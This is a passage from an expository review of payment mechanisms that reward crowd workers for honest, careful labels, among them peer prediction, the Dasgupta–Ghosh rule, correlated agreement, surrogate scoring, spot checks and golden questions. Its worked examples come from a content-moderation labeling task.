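To score worker 1's label, the requester starts from worker 2's prediction, for example that 34 percent of workers will answer "abusive". If worker 1 answers "abusive", the requester moves this number up by 34 points to 68 percent. If she answers "acceptable", the requester moves it down by 34 points to zero. The requester then treats the result as a forecast of worker 3's label and applies the quadratic rule. (When the prediction is above 50 percent, the step is its distance from 100, so the result never leaves the range from 0 to 100.)

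Worker 2's prediction of 34 percent implies that she saw no abuse. If worker 1 did see abuse, worker 3 has a 38 percent chance of seeing it, given both impressions. That is closer to 68 percent than to zero, so reporting "abusive" earns worker 1 more on average. Whatever worker 2 predicted, worker 1 has a reason to want the number raised if she saw abuse and lowered if she didn't. The requester can therefore reward honesty without knowing any of the probabilities. A separate score for their own predictions gives workers a reason to make those honest too.

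In 2013, Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings extended this approach to questions with more than two answers. According to *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016), their method requires the extra assumption that each worker believes an impression is more common among others if she has it herself.

Witkowski and Parkes also developed a form of peer prediction for workers with different priors. A worker predicts a colleague's label before she sees the post and again afterwards. If the worker with the 20 percent prior starts at 38 percent, the requester infers that she saw abuse if she raises her prediction to 45 and that she saw none if she lowers it to 34. The method works only if the requester can collect the first prediction before the worker sees the post.

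The following comparison is largely based on one by Waggoner and Chen:

| Payment | What a worker submits | Must the requester know the probabilities? | Must workers share a prior? | Smallest group | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | A label | No | Yes | 2 | Any number |
| Peer prediction | A label | Yes | Yes | 2 | Any number |
| Bayesian truth serum | A label and a prediction | No | Yes | Very large | Any number |
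| Robust truth serum | A label and a prediction | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Peer prediction for different priors | A prediction before and after | No | No | 2 | 2 |

Output agreement has the fewest requirements, but it is also the only one of the five that can't reward private information in general.

### When everybody answers "acceptable"

These payments make honesty an equilibrium under their assumptions, but they don't remove the equilibria in which nobody looks. The workers' choice may then depend on which equilibrium pays more. On hard posts, the average payments before the cost of effort are:

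| Payment | Everybody is careful and honest | Everybody answers "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement, 5 cents a match | 2.9 cents | 5 cents |
| Peer prediction, quadratic score | 0.767 | 0.885 |
| Bayesian truth serum, α = 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under peer prediction, workers do better if they all answer "acceptable" every time, because their colleagues' labels become perfectly predictable. The simplified bonus makes the problem worse. If everybody answers "abusive", each worker earns 59 cents a post, more than twice the honest average of 26 cents, and saves the 2 cents of effort.

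Under the truth serum, workers who all answer "acceptable" also predict that everybody will. The actual and predicted shares are both 100 percent, so both parts of the score are zero. When α is 1, all workers' scores add up to zero, so no equilibrium can have a higher average than another. A smaller α gives honest workers an advantage, but on hard posts the advantage is always less than 0.05 points, and it has to compensate them for the effort of looking at the post. Kong and Schoenebeck criticize Prelec's analysis because it shows only that the honest equilibrium pays at least as much as the others, and only for an infinitely large crowd.

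People do find the better-paying equilibria. In one experiment that Lehmann reviews, participants quickly learned to coordinate on dishonest answers that earned them more.

### Rewarding disagreement

Kong and Schoenebeck designed the Disagreement Mechanism to make honesty pay more than blind agreement, without requiring the requester to know the workers' prior. It works as follows:

1. Each worker submits a label and a prediction of how the others will answer. The requester divides the workers into two groups.
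2. The requester pairs each worker with a random colleague from her own group. The worker earns a score for predicting her colleague's label, and pays a penalty if they gave the same label but different predictions.
3. The requester subtracts the other group's earnings from each group's payments, so that the payments so far add up to zero. Nobody can influence the other group's earnings, so this doesn't change anybody's best choice.
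4. Each worker receives an extra amount that depends only on the reports of two other workers. If those two gave different labels, she earns more the further apart their predictions are. If they gave the same label, she loses more the further apart their predictions are.

The penalty in step 2 makes an honest label worthwhile. A worker who sees abuse should predict that 45 percent of her colleagues will answer "abusive". If she then labels the post "acceptable", she is penalized for the difference between her prediction and the 34 percent predicted by colleagues who gave the same label. She could avoid this penalty by also predicting 34 percent, but then she would expect a lower score for predicting labels.

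Since the other payments cancel out, the average worker earns exactly what step 4 pays. If everybody answers "acceptable" and predicts the same of everyone else, that is zero. To measure the distance between two predictions p and q, Kong and Schoenebeck add up (√p − √q)² over the possible labels. For honest workers with different labels on a hard post, it is

(√0.447 − √0.339)² + (√0.553 − √0.661)² = 0.0124

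Two honest workers disagree on 42 percent of hard posts and make identical predictions whenever they agree, so the average payment is 0.42 × 0.0124, or about 0.005.

Workers also earn less when they are only partly honest. Suppose that workers who see abuse report it only half the time. The correct predictions are then 22 percent for workers who see abuse and 17 percent for those who don't, much closer together than the 45 and 34 percent under full honesty. Kong and Schoenebeck use information monotonicity, the general fact that scrambling two probability distributions in the same way can't move them further apart. They prove that honesty pays strictly more than any other equilibrium in which all workers follow the same strategy, with one kind of exception.

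The exception is an agreement to swap the labels, so that everybody writes "acceptable" for abuse and "abusive" for everything else. A payment that doesn't depend on the workers' prior can't always make honesty pay more than this. In one queue 20 percent of posts are abusive, and in the other 80 percent are. Honest workers in either queue submit the same pattern of reports as workers who swap labels in the other, so the requester has to pay them the same. If honesty always paid more than swapping, honest workers in each queue would have to earn more than honest workers in the other, which is impossible.

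Label swapping is probably not a serious threat. In the published 2018 version, Kong and Schoenebeck call these equilibria "unnatural" because all the workers would have to coordinate. Swapping labels also saves workers no effort, since they still have to look at every post. A requester who knows that most posts are acceptable could notice that most are labeled "abusive" and reverse the labels.

Workers who follow different strategies are a bigger concern. Kong and Schoenebeck give an example that can be adapted to four moderators in two groups of two. In each group, one moderator always answers "abusive" and predicts that her partner will answer "acceptable", while her partner does the reverse. All their predictions are correct, and none of them gains by changing her report. They all earn far more than honest workers without looking at any posts, because workers with different labels make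 opposite predictions.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove that, with two labels and n workers, such schemes can add at most about 11.3/√n to the average score, so the possible gain shrinks as the group grows. On hard posts, where honesty earns only 0.005, this limit falls below the honest payment only when more than four million workers label the same post. Real gains may be much smaller than this worst-case limit, but the limit doesn't protect a requester who buys a few labels for each post.

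The result is even weaker when forming an impression takes effort, because Kong and Schoenebeck assume that workers already have their impressions. If looking at a post costs a worker 2 cents, the requester has to pay more than $3.83 per point before careful workers on hard posts do better than workers who all answer "acceptable". The requester also has to collect a prediction with every label, which takes more time.

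Part of the difficulty comes from scoring each post separately. Two careful workers who read an acceptable post will often both label it "acceptable", and so will two workers who never read the posts. The requester can tell the pairs apart only by how they label other posts.

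## How do payments across many questions reward effort?

Workers who read the posts agree more often about the same post than about two different posts, while workers who always answer "acceptable" agree every time in both cases. In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh based a payment on this difference. A worker gains when her label matches a colleague's for the same post, and she loses the amount of agreement the requester would expect between them on unrelated posts.

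### The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule

The requester pairs each worker with a random colleague who has labeled some of the same posts, and doesn't tell either of them who the other is. For each post that both have labeled, she calculates a score:

1. Give the worker 1 point if the two labels match and 0 if they don't.
2. Pick d other posts that the worker labeled and d that the colleague labeled, with no post in both sets.
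3. Calculate how often the two would match if each drew a label at random from her own set.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 1.

If 1 stands for "abusive" and 0 for "acceptable", the score is

[xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)] − [x̄ȳ + (1 − x̄)(1 − ȳ)]

where x and y are the two labels for the shared post, and x̄ and ȳ are the shares of "abusive" labels in the two comparison sets. Suppose the worker flagged one of four comparison posts and her colleague flagged two of four. They would match by chance on 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5, or half of the posts. A match on the shared post then scores 0.5 and a mismatch scores −0.5. The requester adds up the scores and pays a fixed amount of money per point.

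The score paid to each worker equals, on average, the numerator of Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance. Two careful workers on easy posts each get an average of 0.82 − 0.615 = 0.205.

| The two workers | Match on the same post | Match on different posts | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful, easy posts | 82% | 61.5% | 0.205 |
| Both careful, hard posts | 58% | 52.9% | 0.051 |
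| One careful, one always "acceptable", easy posts | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| Both toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always "acceptable" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Since looking costs 2 cents, a point has to be worth about 10 cents on easy posts and 39 cents on hard ones. The requester doesn't know the cost of looking, so she would have to find the right amount by trial and error.

In general, a careful and honest worker's average score is

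2π(1 − π)(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

where π is the share of abusive posts, p is her accuracy and q is her colleague's. The score is small when one label is rare. If only 2 percent of easy posts were abusive, it would be 0.025, and a point would have to be worth 80 cents.

Single scores also vary a lot. With one comparison post for each worker, a careful worker on hard posts scores 1 on about 27 percent of posts and −1 on about 22 percent. Over 100 hard posts, her total still falls below zero about one time in five. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 point per post so that nobody owes money. At 39 cents a point, this raises the average payment for a hard post from 2 cents to 41. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* looks for rules that suit workers who dislike risk, and it also starts from agreement payments of this kind because each score can take only a few values.

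### Why a minority opinion now pays

Under simple agreement, a worker who saw abuse in a hard post could expect to earn more by answering "acceptable", because a careful colleague would flag the post with probability only 0.447. The subtraction corrects this. Each label counts once toward a match on its own post and, on average, once in the comparison for another post. If the worker answers "abusive", she gains the probability that her colleague flags this post and loses the probability that her colleague flags some other post. That answer therefore earns her 0.447 − 0.38 = 0.067 on average, while "acceptable" earns her 0.553 − 0.62 = −0.067.

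If she saw no abuse, answering "acceptable" earns her 0.041 and answering "abusive" earns her −0.041. She therefore earns more by answering honestly in both cases, even though she expects most colleagues to answer "acceptable" whatever she saw.

The requester doesn't have to know how many posts are abusive or how accurate the workers are. Payments based on a single post needed one cutoff for the ordinary queue and another for the queue of user complaints. Payments across many posts use the colleague's rate of flagging posts as the cutoff. That rate is 38 percent in the ordinary queue and 62 percent in the complaints queue, so the same rule works in both.

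The rule still can't reward a moderator for being the only one who understands a slang term. Her colleagues answer "acceptable" on every post that uses it, so if the batch contains only such posts, she scores zero on average whatever she reports. If a few such posts appear among easy ones, she does worse by being honest. Her colleagues flag 26 percent of the other posts, so on a post with the term she gains 0.26 by answering "acceptable" and loses 0.26 by correctly flagging an insult.

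### Which equilibria remain

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium if the payment per point is high enough, and that no worker scores higher in any other equilibrium. This holds even if workers differ in accuracy and can treat each post differently. The result requires every worker to be right more than half the time and the posts to look alike until she reads them. Each of her labels must also appear in the same number of comparison sets, because otherwise she could gain by misreporting labels that count more or less than the others.

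Careful work is one of several equilibria. Workers can also all answer "acceptable", but then they score zero. If they all look carefully but swap the two labels, they score as much as honest workers would, though Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this strategy unnatural and risky.

Unlike payments for simple agreement, these payments don't reward shirking more than honest work. At 20 cents a point, careful workers earn 4.1 cents per easy post, or 2.1 cents after subtracting the cost of effort, and shirkers earn nothing. A worker who expects her colleagues to shirk may still shirk too, because her score is proportional to the share of colleagues who look at the posts. At this rate, looking earns her enough to cover her effort only if at least 49 percent of them also look.

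Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that any positive share of trustworthy workers is enough to remove the shirking equilibria, even if the requester doesn't know who they are. But the payment per point has to grow as that share shrinks. If only one colleague in a hundred looks carefully at easy posts, a point must be worth almost $10 before anyone else has a reason to look.

### More than two labels

Suppose moderators label each post "acceptable", "rude" or "abusive". The table shows how many percentage points more or less often two careful moderators have each pair of impressions when they read the same post than when they read unrelated posts. The numbers are invented for illustration.

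| Worker sees | Colleague sees "acceptable" | Colleague sees "rude" | Colleague sees "abusive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" | +14 | −5 | −9 |
| "Rude" | −5 | +3 | +2 |
| "Abusive" | −9 | +2 | +7 |

When one worker finds a post rude, her colleague is more likely than usual to find it abusive, since the two categories are close. If the requester pays only for identical labels, honest workers score the sum of the diagonal, 0.24. If both workers instead answer "abusive" whenever they see either rudeness or abuse, their score also includes the two entries of +2 and rises to 0.28. The requester then can't tell which posts are merely rude.

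Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, solved this problem with the correlated agreement mechanism. It counts two labels as a match whenever their entry in the table is positive, so "rude" and "abusive" now match. The score for honest workers is the sum of all the positive entries, 0.28, and no strategy can do better. A worker who ignores the posts scores zero, because every row and column of the table adds up to zero. With two labels and workers who are usually right, the mechanism is the same as the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule.

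In this example, workers neither gain nor lose by merging "rude" and "abusive". The two rows have the same pattern of plus and minus signs, so the mechanism treats the labels as interchangeable. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) shows that if no two rows and no two columns have the same pattern, honesty is strictly best when colleagues are honest. This condition holds on a five-point grading scale where each grade has a plus sign only with itself and its neighbors, because every row and every column is different.

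Shnayder and colleagues checked how often such problems arise, using 325,523 grades that students in 17 online courses gave each other on 104 questions. Paying only for identical grades was safe from merging on about a third of the questions with three possible grades and on none of the questions with more than three. On roughly half of all the questions, no two grades had the same pattern.

The requester needs to know only the signs of the entries in the table, not their sizes. She can estimate the signs from the workers' own labels by splitting the posts into two halves and using the signs estimated from each half to score the other. Workers could try to influence the estimates, but the signs that honest labels produce also allow the highest score, so with enough posts workers can gain very little from manipulation. The number of posts required grows roughly with the cube of the number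 of possible labels.

### Why distorting a label doesn't help

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, gave a general explanation of why these payments work. They pay each worker for the mutual information between her labels and a colleague's, meaning how much one person's label reveals about the other's. One way to measure it is

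Σ |P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)|

where the sum covers all pairs of labels, P(x, y) is how often the pair occurs on the same post, and P(x)P(y) is how often it would occur if the labels were unrelated. On easy posts, each of the four pairs contributes 0.1024, for a total of 0.41. Half of that is 0.205, which is the Dasgupta–Ghosh score.

A worker learns about her colleague's impression only through her own. Nothing she does to her impression before reporting it, such as hiding part of it, adding random errors or ignoring it, can make her report reveal more about the colleague's label than the impression did. This is the data-processing inequality. A worker who reports only half of the abuse she sees on easy posts halves her score to 0.102. Swapping the labels loses no information, so it pays as much as honesty.

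Paying workers according to the measure itself gives a stronger guarantee than the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule. If a careful colleague swaps her labels, an honest worker's Dasgupta–Ghosh score on easy posts becomes −0.205, so the honest worker would score higher by swapping too. The measure uses absolute values, so half of it is still 0.205 after the colleague's swap. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that under this payment rule, honesty maximizes a worker's payment whatever the others do, although swapping can tie with it.

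The proof assumes infinitely many questions. With few posts, chance patterns look like information. Two people who label 20 posts by tossing coins would score about 0.09 on average, more than careful workers' true score of 0.051 on hard posts. The Dasgupta–Ghosh rule avoids this because chance matches and mismatches cancel out on average.

### Correcting for a colleague's mistakes

Liu and Chen instead use surrogate scoring rules. They treat another worker's label as a faulty copy of the true label and adjust the payment so that the worker earns, on average, what they would have earned if the requester knew the true label.

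Let S₁ be the amount that the worker's label would earn if the post were known to be abusive, and S₀ the amount if it were known to be acceptable. As before, e₊ is how often the colleague misses abuse and e₋ is how often she flags an acceptable post. The worker earns

[(1 − e₋)S₁ − e₊S₀] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) if the colleague answers "abusive", and

[(1 − e₊)S₀ − e₋S₁] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) if the colleague answers "acceptable".

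When the truth was available, a correct "abusive" paid 5 units and a correct "acceptable" paid 1.25. With a careful colleague on easy posts, both error rates are 10 percent, and the payments become:

| Worker's label | Colleague answers "abusive" | Colleague answers "acceptable" | Average if the post is abusive | Average if it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 5.63 | −0.63 | 5 | 0 |
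| Acceptable | −0.16 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.25 |

The last two columns equal the payments with known truth, so the colleague's mistakes cancel out on average. A careful worker therefore earns the same on average as with known truth, and a unit worth a little more than 5 cents still covers her effort.

The correction makes payments less predictable, especially when the colleague is often wrong. A worker who labels a hard post "abusive" earns 8.75 units if the colleague agrees and loses 3.75 if she doesn't. At 5 cents a unit, that is a gain of 44 cents or a loss of 19, whereas a requester who knew the truth would pay 25 cents or nothing.

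The requester can estimate the error rates without knowing any correct answers if at least three people label each post. She counts how often a randomly chosen worker flags a post, how often two workers both flag it and how often all three do. On easy posts, these rates are 26, 17 and 14.7 percent. Liu and Chen prove that the three numbers determine both error rates and the share of abusive posts if she knows whether more or fewer than half of the posts are abusive. Otherwise, she couldn't tell honest workers from workers who swap the labels.

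Liu and Chen call the full method the uniform dominant truth serum. With enough workers and posts, honesty is a worker's best choice whatever strategies her colleagues use, as long as each worker treats all her posts the same way. If the colleagues' labels contain no information, the method detects this and pays nothing. In tests on seven datasets of human judgments, the method's scores ranked reports much as scores based on the true answers did.

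### Fewer posts and different workers

Estimating error rates or signs takes many posts. Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a payment that works with twice as many posts as there are labels, so four are enough for "acceptable" and "abusive". The requester divides the posts into two halves and calculates this number for each half:

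(posts both flagged × posts neither flagged) − (posts only the worker flagged × posts only the colleague flagged)

She then pays the worker in proportion to the product of the two numbers. The formula for each number is the determinant of the table of label pairs. The determinant averages zero if either person ignores the posts. Any distortion of the labels multiplies that average by a factor between −1 and 1, so honesty is best whatever the colleague does, again assuming each worker treats all her posts alike.

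The small number of posts makes the payment very volatile. Two careful workers who label four hard posts have an average product of only 0.0026. To cover 8 cents of effort, the requester would have to pay about $30 a point, and each worker would gain $30, lose $30 or get nothing. Larger batches reduce this problem, but then the low minimum number of posts matters less.

A worker may need to label only one post if many other people label many other posts. *The Square Root Agreement Rule for Incentivizing Truthful Feedback on Online Platforms* (2015) proposes paying workers for each match and dividing the payment by the square root of how often pairs of workers match on that label. On hard posts, honest workers average 1.05 points, while workers who all answer "acceptable" average 1. Kong points out that under this rule, honesty is the best equilibrium only among those in which everybody follows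 the same strategy.

Correlated agreement works even when some workers are better than others, as long as the signs in the table are the same for every pair of workers. If the signs differ between pairs, a later version first groups workers who label in similar ways.

Other extensions handle more complicated reports and sabotage. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Water from Two Rocks*, extend the comparison between same and different items to workers who report probabilities. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) uses machine learning to find the scoring function, but its guarantees are only approximate. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, allow for some workers colluding against the requester. One estimation method they build on has a guarantee only if at most one in 900 workers colludes this way.

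### When posts look different before anyone reads them

All these payments assume that workers can't tell the posts apart until they read them. Suppose the requester mixes equal numbers of posts from the ordinary queue and the complaints queue, and labels each post with its queue. Workers who answer "acceptable" for the ordinary queue and "abusive" for the complaints queue, without reading the posts, match on every shared post. They match half the time on randomly chosen different posts, so they score 0.5. Careful workers on easy posts match on 82 percent of shared posts and 50 percent of different ones, so they score 0.32. The requester can prevent this by taking comparison posts from the same queue. Workers who ignore the posts then score zero again, and careful workers score 0.205.

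Differences in difficulty are harder to deal with when workers can see them. Dasgupta and Ghosh acknowledge that workers who can recognize hard items in advance have a reason to skip them. At 20 cents a point, careful work earns 4.1 cents on an easy post but 1 cent on a hard one, which doesn't cover the cost of the effort. If the requester raises the price to 39 cents a point, she pays about 8 cents for each easy post, four times the worker's cost of looking at it.

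### When workers share mistakes or shortcuts

The Dasgupta–Ghosh score measures what workers' reports have in common, which may not be the truth. Suppose all the moderators learned the same mistaken conventions and so make the same errors on hard posts. Their labels then always match, and their score rises from 0.051 to 0.471, although each moderator is still right only 70 percent of the time. They still have a reason to look at the posts and report honestly, but the requester can't use their score to measure accuracy.

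Surrogate scoring rules depend even more on independent errors. If workers all make the same mistakes, any two or three of them will all flag the same post exactly as often as one worker flags it, so the requester would conclude that their labels are perfect.

Workers can also all use the same shortcut instead of working carefully. Shnayder and colleagues note that students could grade essays by length or average syllables per word, and that workers sorting images could go by the color of the top-left pixel. They show that workers have no reason to use a shortcut if the highest score it could earn is below the score for careful work.

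Shortcuts often don't meet this condition. In the earlier example, a fifth of the easy posts contain a swear word, but only half of those are abusive. If workers all flag the posts with swear words, their labels always match and they score 0.32, compared with 0.205 for careful workers. They also save nearly all the effort.

Even if all her colleagues are careful, a worker who judges posts by whether they contain swear words scores 0.096. At 10 cents a point, she earns almost 1 cent per post for almost no effort, whereas careful work earns her 0.05 cents after accounting for her effort. The requester has to pay more than 18 cents a point to make careful work an equilibrium again. At any price per point, workers still earn more in the equilibrium where everyone looks for swear words than in the one where everyone is careful.

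A requester who suspects this shortcut can separate the posts with swear words from the rest and take comparison posts only from the same group. Workers who look for swear words then give every post in a group the same label and score zero, while careful workers still score 0.176. Kong and Schoenebeck's scheme for experts uses the same principle to pay for information that methods that take less effort don't provide. Newer payment schemes apply it to answers from a chatbot.

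The correction works only for shortcuts the requester has thought of. To find others, she needs evidence that doesn't come from the same workers, such as her own reading of some of the posts.

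## What does checking a small share of the answers achieve?

Trusted answers to even a few posts give the requester evidence that workers can't alter by all using the same shortcut. She can mix in gold questions, which are posts whose correct labels she already has, or run spot checks, in which an expert labels some of the posts after the worker has finished. Both methods give workers a reason to look at every post if they can't tell which ones will be checked.

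### How large the bonus has to be

Suppose the requester checks 5 percent of the easy posts and pays a bonus for each checked label that is correct. A worker has to look at 20 posts, on average, for each one that is checked, which takes 40 cents' worth of effort. To make that effort worthwhile, looking has to improve her chance of being correct enough to raise her expected bonus on the checked post by at least 40 cents.

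If 20 percent of the checked posts are abusive, as in the usual mix, a careful worker passes 90 percent of the checks and one who always answers "acceptable" without looking passes 80 percent. Looking adds 10 percentage points, so the bonus must exceed 40 cents divided by 0.1, or $4. If half of the checked posts are abusive, the worker who never looks passes only 50 percent. Looking then adds 40 points, and any bonus above $1 is enough.

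| Checked posts | Careful worker passes | Always "acceptable" passes | Bonus must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 20% abusive | 90% | 80% | $4 |
| Easy, half abusive | 90% | 50% | $1 |
| Hard, 20% abusive | 70% | 80% | No bonus works |
| Hard, half abusive | 70% | 50% | $2 |

A requester who picks her spot checks at random can't choose the mix of posts, but she can get the same effect with Liu and Chen's rule, which pays four times as much for a correct "abusive" as for a correct "acceptable". On easy posts, the bonus would have to exceed $2.50 for "abusive" and about 63 cents for "acceptable". With either method, she pays at least 4.5 cents a post on average, compared with at least 18 cents with equal bonuses and the usual mix.

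Checks also work against shortcuts that the requester hasn't thought of. For example, a worker who flags every easy post with a swear word passes 69 percent of the checks when half of the checked posts are abusive, so the bonus has to exceed about $1.88 for reading the posts to pay better.

She could also check fewer posts and pay more for each. If she checks only one post in 200 and pays just over $10, a careful worker still earns about 4.5 cents a post on average. But a worker who labels 100 posts has a 61 percent chance that none of them are checked and the worker earns nothing. *Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that heavy fines for wrong answers would also make rare checks effective, but in most real jobs the payment can't fall below zero.

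Dasgupta and Ghosh call random checking "very wasteful of effort" at the scale needed to motivate workers. In the moderation task, whether it is wasteful depends on what the expert charges. Their rule costs at least 12 cents per easy post if the requester adds a point per post so that nobody owes money. Checking 5 percent of the posts costs 4.5 cents per post in bonuses plus a twentieth of the expert's fee, so it is cheaper if the expert charges less than about $1.45 a post. For biopsy slides, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would probably be cheaper.

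### Do peer payments still help when some truth is available?

A requester who can buy some trusted answers can use them alone or combine them with a peer-based payment. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that the combination can be worse than using the trusted answers alone. Their main example is peer grading, where students mark each other's essays and teaching assistants can mark a few. Students who grade by an essay's length or formatting all get the same signal with little effort, and that signal may be unrelated to quality.

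A payment based only on graders' reports can't guarantee that honest work is their best option, unless the designer knows the probabilities involved. Suppose graders can get a signal without effort, and its pattern across essays and graders exactly matches that of careful grades. The payment depends only on the pattern of reports, so graders who all report this signal are paid the same as if they had graded carefully. They also save the effort, so they are all better off.

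Gao and colleagues then compare two schemes. In both, the requester checks some of the items and rewards agreement with a trusted label. On the unchecked items, she pays a fixed amount in one scheme and uses peer prediction in the other. Under the fixed amount, a worker's pay doesn't depend on her colleagues at all. Honest work is her best choice, whatever they do, once the requester checks more than this share:

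cost of effort / (average reward per check for careful work − average reward per check for the best answer without effort)

With a $1 bonus, half of the checked posts abusive and the swear-word shortcut available, this comes to 2/(90 − 68.75), or 9.4 percent.

If the requester pays for the unchecked posts by the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, at 20 cents a point, workers who all look for swear words earn 6.4 cents on each unchecked post, while workers who are all careful earn 4.1 cents. A worker who reads the posts while her colleagues look for swear words earns only 1.9 cents and has to do the extra work of reading. The requester has to check 18 percent of the posts before careful work pays everyone more than the shortcut does, and 25 percent before the shortcut stops being an equilibrium. The peer payments roughly double the number of checks she needs.

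Gao and colleagues prove that, when all workers can see the same signal without effort, adding peer prediction never reduces the share of answers that must be checked by this standard. Their proof covers nearly all the payment rules that don't require knowing the probabilities, including the Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, correlated agreement and the robust truth serum. They also report that a grading system with checks and fixed payments worked well in a large class over three years.

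But Gao and colleagues set a demanding standard, requiring honest work to pay better than every alternative the workers could settle on together. At 20 cents a point, careful work is already an equilibrium without any checks, so a requester who trusts her workers to settle on it needs none. Whether peer payments reduce or increase the number of checks needed therefore depends largely on how likely workers are to find a common shortcut.

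Xu and colleagues object to several of Gao and colleagues' assumptions. The first is that the reward for a passed check is fixed, when a larger reward would reduce the number of checks needed. This is true, but in the moderation task a larger reward reduces the checks needed under both schemes. With a $10 bonus, the required share falls to 0.9 percent without peer payments and 2.0 percent with them, so the scheme with peer payments still needs about twice as many checks. Gao and colleagues also add up separate payments for each item, whereas a tournament, which pays workers according to the rank of their total scores, often motivates effort at a lower cost. Finally, they assume that workers who make no effort all receive the same signal, which Xu and colleagues argue amounts to assuming from the start that peer prediction is worthless.

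Xu and colleagues measure the value of peer payments by calculating the share of items a requester would have to check to motivate workers equally well. They simulated 50 workers who each labeled 50 of 500 items, with five workers per item and four possible labels. Each worker's pay depended on how many others she outscored. When the goal was to keep effort at 60 percent of the maximum, correlated agreement worked as well as checking slightly less than half of the items, and simple output agreement worked as well as checking more than 60 percent. Peer payments were equivalent to checking a much smaller share when everybody made little effort, because the other workers' labels were then mostly noise.

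These figures are high partly because the simulation leaves out shortcuts. Workers always report what they see, and a worker who makes no effort sees something random and unrelated to what her colleagues see. This helps explain how output agreement could come out ahead. Real workers could all give the same label, tie for every place in the tournament and divide the same prize money without looking at anything. Xu and colleagues accept that the existence of signals that take little effort to observe is a strong criticism of peer prediction in practice. Someone comparing chatbot responses, for example, can judge more easily which one sounds authoritative than which one is true, and labels based on that impression may teach a model to make things up.

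A requester can also build a chain of trusted answers. *Deep Bayesian Trust* (2018), by Goel and Faltings, describes a scheme in which the requester gives gold questions to a small number of workers, which stays fixed however large the crowd becomes. She then uses those workers' answers to other items to check the next group, whose answers she uses to check the group after that. Because she compares each worker with someone who already had a reason to be honest, the crowd can't settle on a shortcut together. But a careful moderator's labels on easy posts are right only 90 percent of the time, so they separate careful colleagues from careless ones less sharply than perfect labels would.

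### Working only as hard as the test requires

Many employers pay a base amount plus a single bonus if the worker does well enough on the checked items overall, which is simpler than paying a bonus for each passed check. Liu and colleagues analyze this contract in their paper on golden questions, their name for gold questions. The company announces the terms, and the worker then decides how committed to be, weighing expected pay against effort. She dislikes risk, so the company has to compensate her for the chance of losing the bonus through bad luck. The company estimates her commitment from n golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

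Liu and colleagues compare the company's gains with an ideal case in which it can observe commitment directly and pay for exactly the right amount. With the best pass-or-fail contract, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to

1 / √(n log n)

Quadrupling the number of questions, for example from 25 to 100, would therefore still leave about 42 percent of the shortfall, if the formula already holds for tests this small.

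This is slow because a strategic worker changes her behavior when the test becomes more accurate. If her commitment were fixed above the passing mark, the chance of failing her by mistake would shrink exponentially as the test grew. Suppose that half of the gold posts are abusive, all are easy, and a moderator needs 70 percent correct to win the bonus. With 20 gold posts, she has a 99.8 percent chance of passing if she looks at every post and a 75 percent chance if she looks at only 60 percent of them and answers "acceptable" on the rest. With 1,000 gold posts, looking at 60 percent is enough to give her a 99.8 percent chance.

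The larger test removes most of the luck, so the worker has less reason to work harder to guard against bad luck. The requester can respond by raising the passing mark, but then a worker who does exactly what the requester wants is close to the mark and sometimes fails. In the model, the worker's safety margin above the mark shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log n / n), and her chance of failing anyway follows the slow formula above.

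Liu and colleagues compare this contract with linear pay in *How Humans Help LLMs*, a companion paper they have since revised. Linear pay rises steadily with the share of checks a worker passes, like the $1 bonus for each passed check in the moderation task. The shortfall under linear pay shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so making the test four times as long cuts the shortfall to a quarter. They prove that no other kind of contract can improve on that rate.

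Linear pay does better because it has no passing mark. A worker who skips a few more posts always loses a little pay on average, however well she is doing, and a single unlucky answer lowers her pay only slightly. Earlier research found that pass-or-fail contracts were best, but in models where workers choose from a short list of effort levels. A worker who must look at either every post or none can't cut back to just above the mark. Real moderators can look at 60 or 65 percent of their posts, so the newer model fits them better.

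The advantage depends on the worker disliking risk. If she cares only about her average pay, linear pay achieves the ideal result however few items the company checks. The formulas also describe only how fast the shortfall shrinks as tests get longer, so they don't show which contract is better for a particular number of questions. In their paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues add that the passing mark also gives the company clearer control over how committed the worker will be.

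### Which questions make good tests

Liu and colleagues derive two criteria for golden questions from their model. The answers should be certain, and the questions should have the same format as the rest, since workers who recognize golden questions can save their effort for those. Certainty is harder with preference labels, which often have no right answer. One of their examples is a pair of chatbot responses on the history of the bed. Both cover similar material competently, so the company can't tell from a worker's choice whether she read them.

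To find suitable pairs cheaply, Liu and colleagues use a reward model to estimate the chance that people prefer the first response in each pair. They pick the pairs with estimates closest to 0 or 100 percent and suggest that experts then review the selection. They tested the idea on six preference datasets. In most of them, the model's prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90 percent of the pairs when they looked only at the tenth where the model was most confident. In one dataset, however, the labels came from GPT-4 rather than people, so agreement there shows only that two models had similar preferences.

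They then ran an experiment with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. Each annotator saw nine pairs of responses to prompts about harmful or sensitive topics and had to choose the safer response from each pair. Two of the nine pairs were golden questions, and annotators who answered both correctly received a bonus worth half of their base pay.

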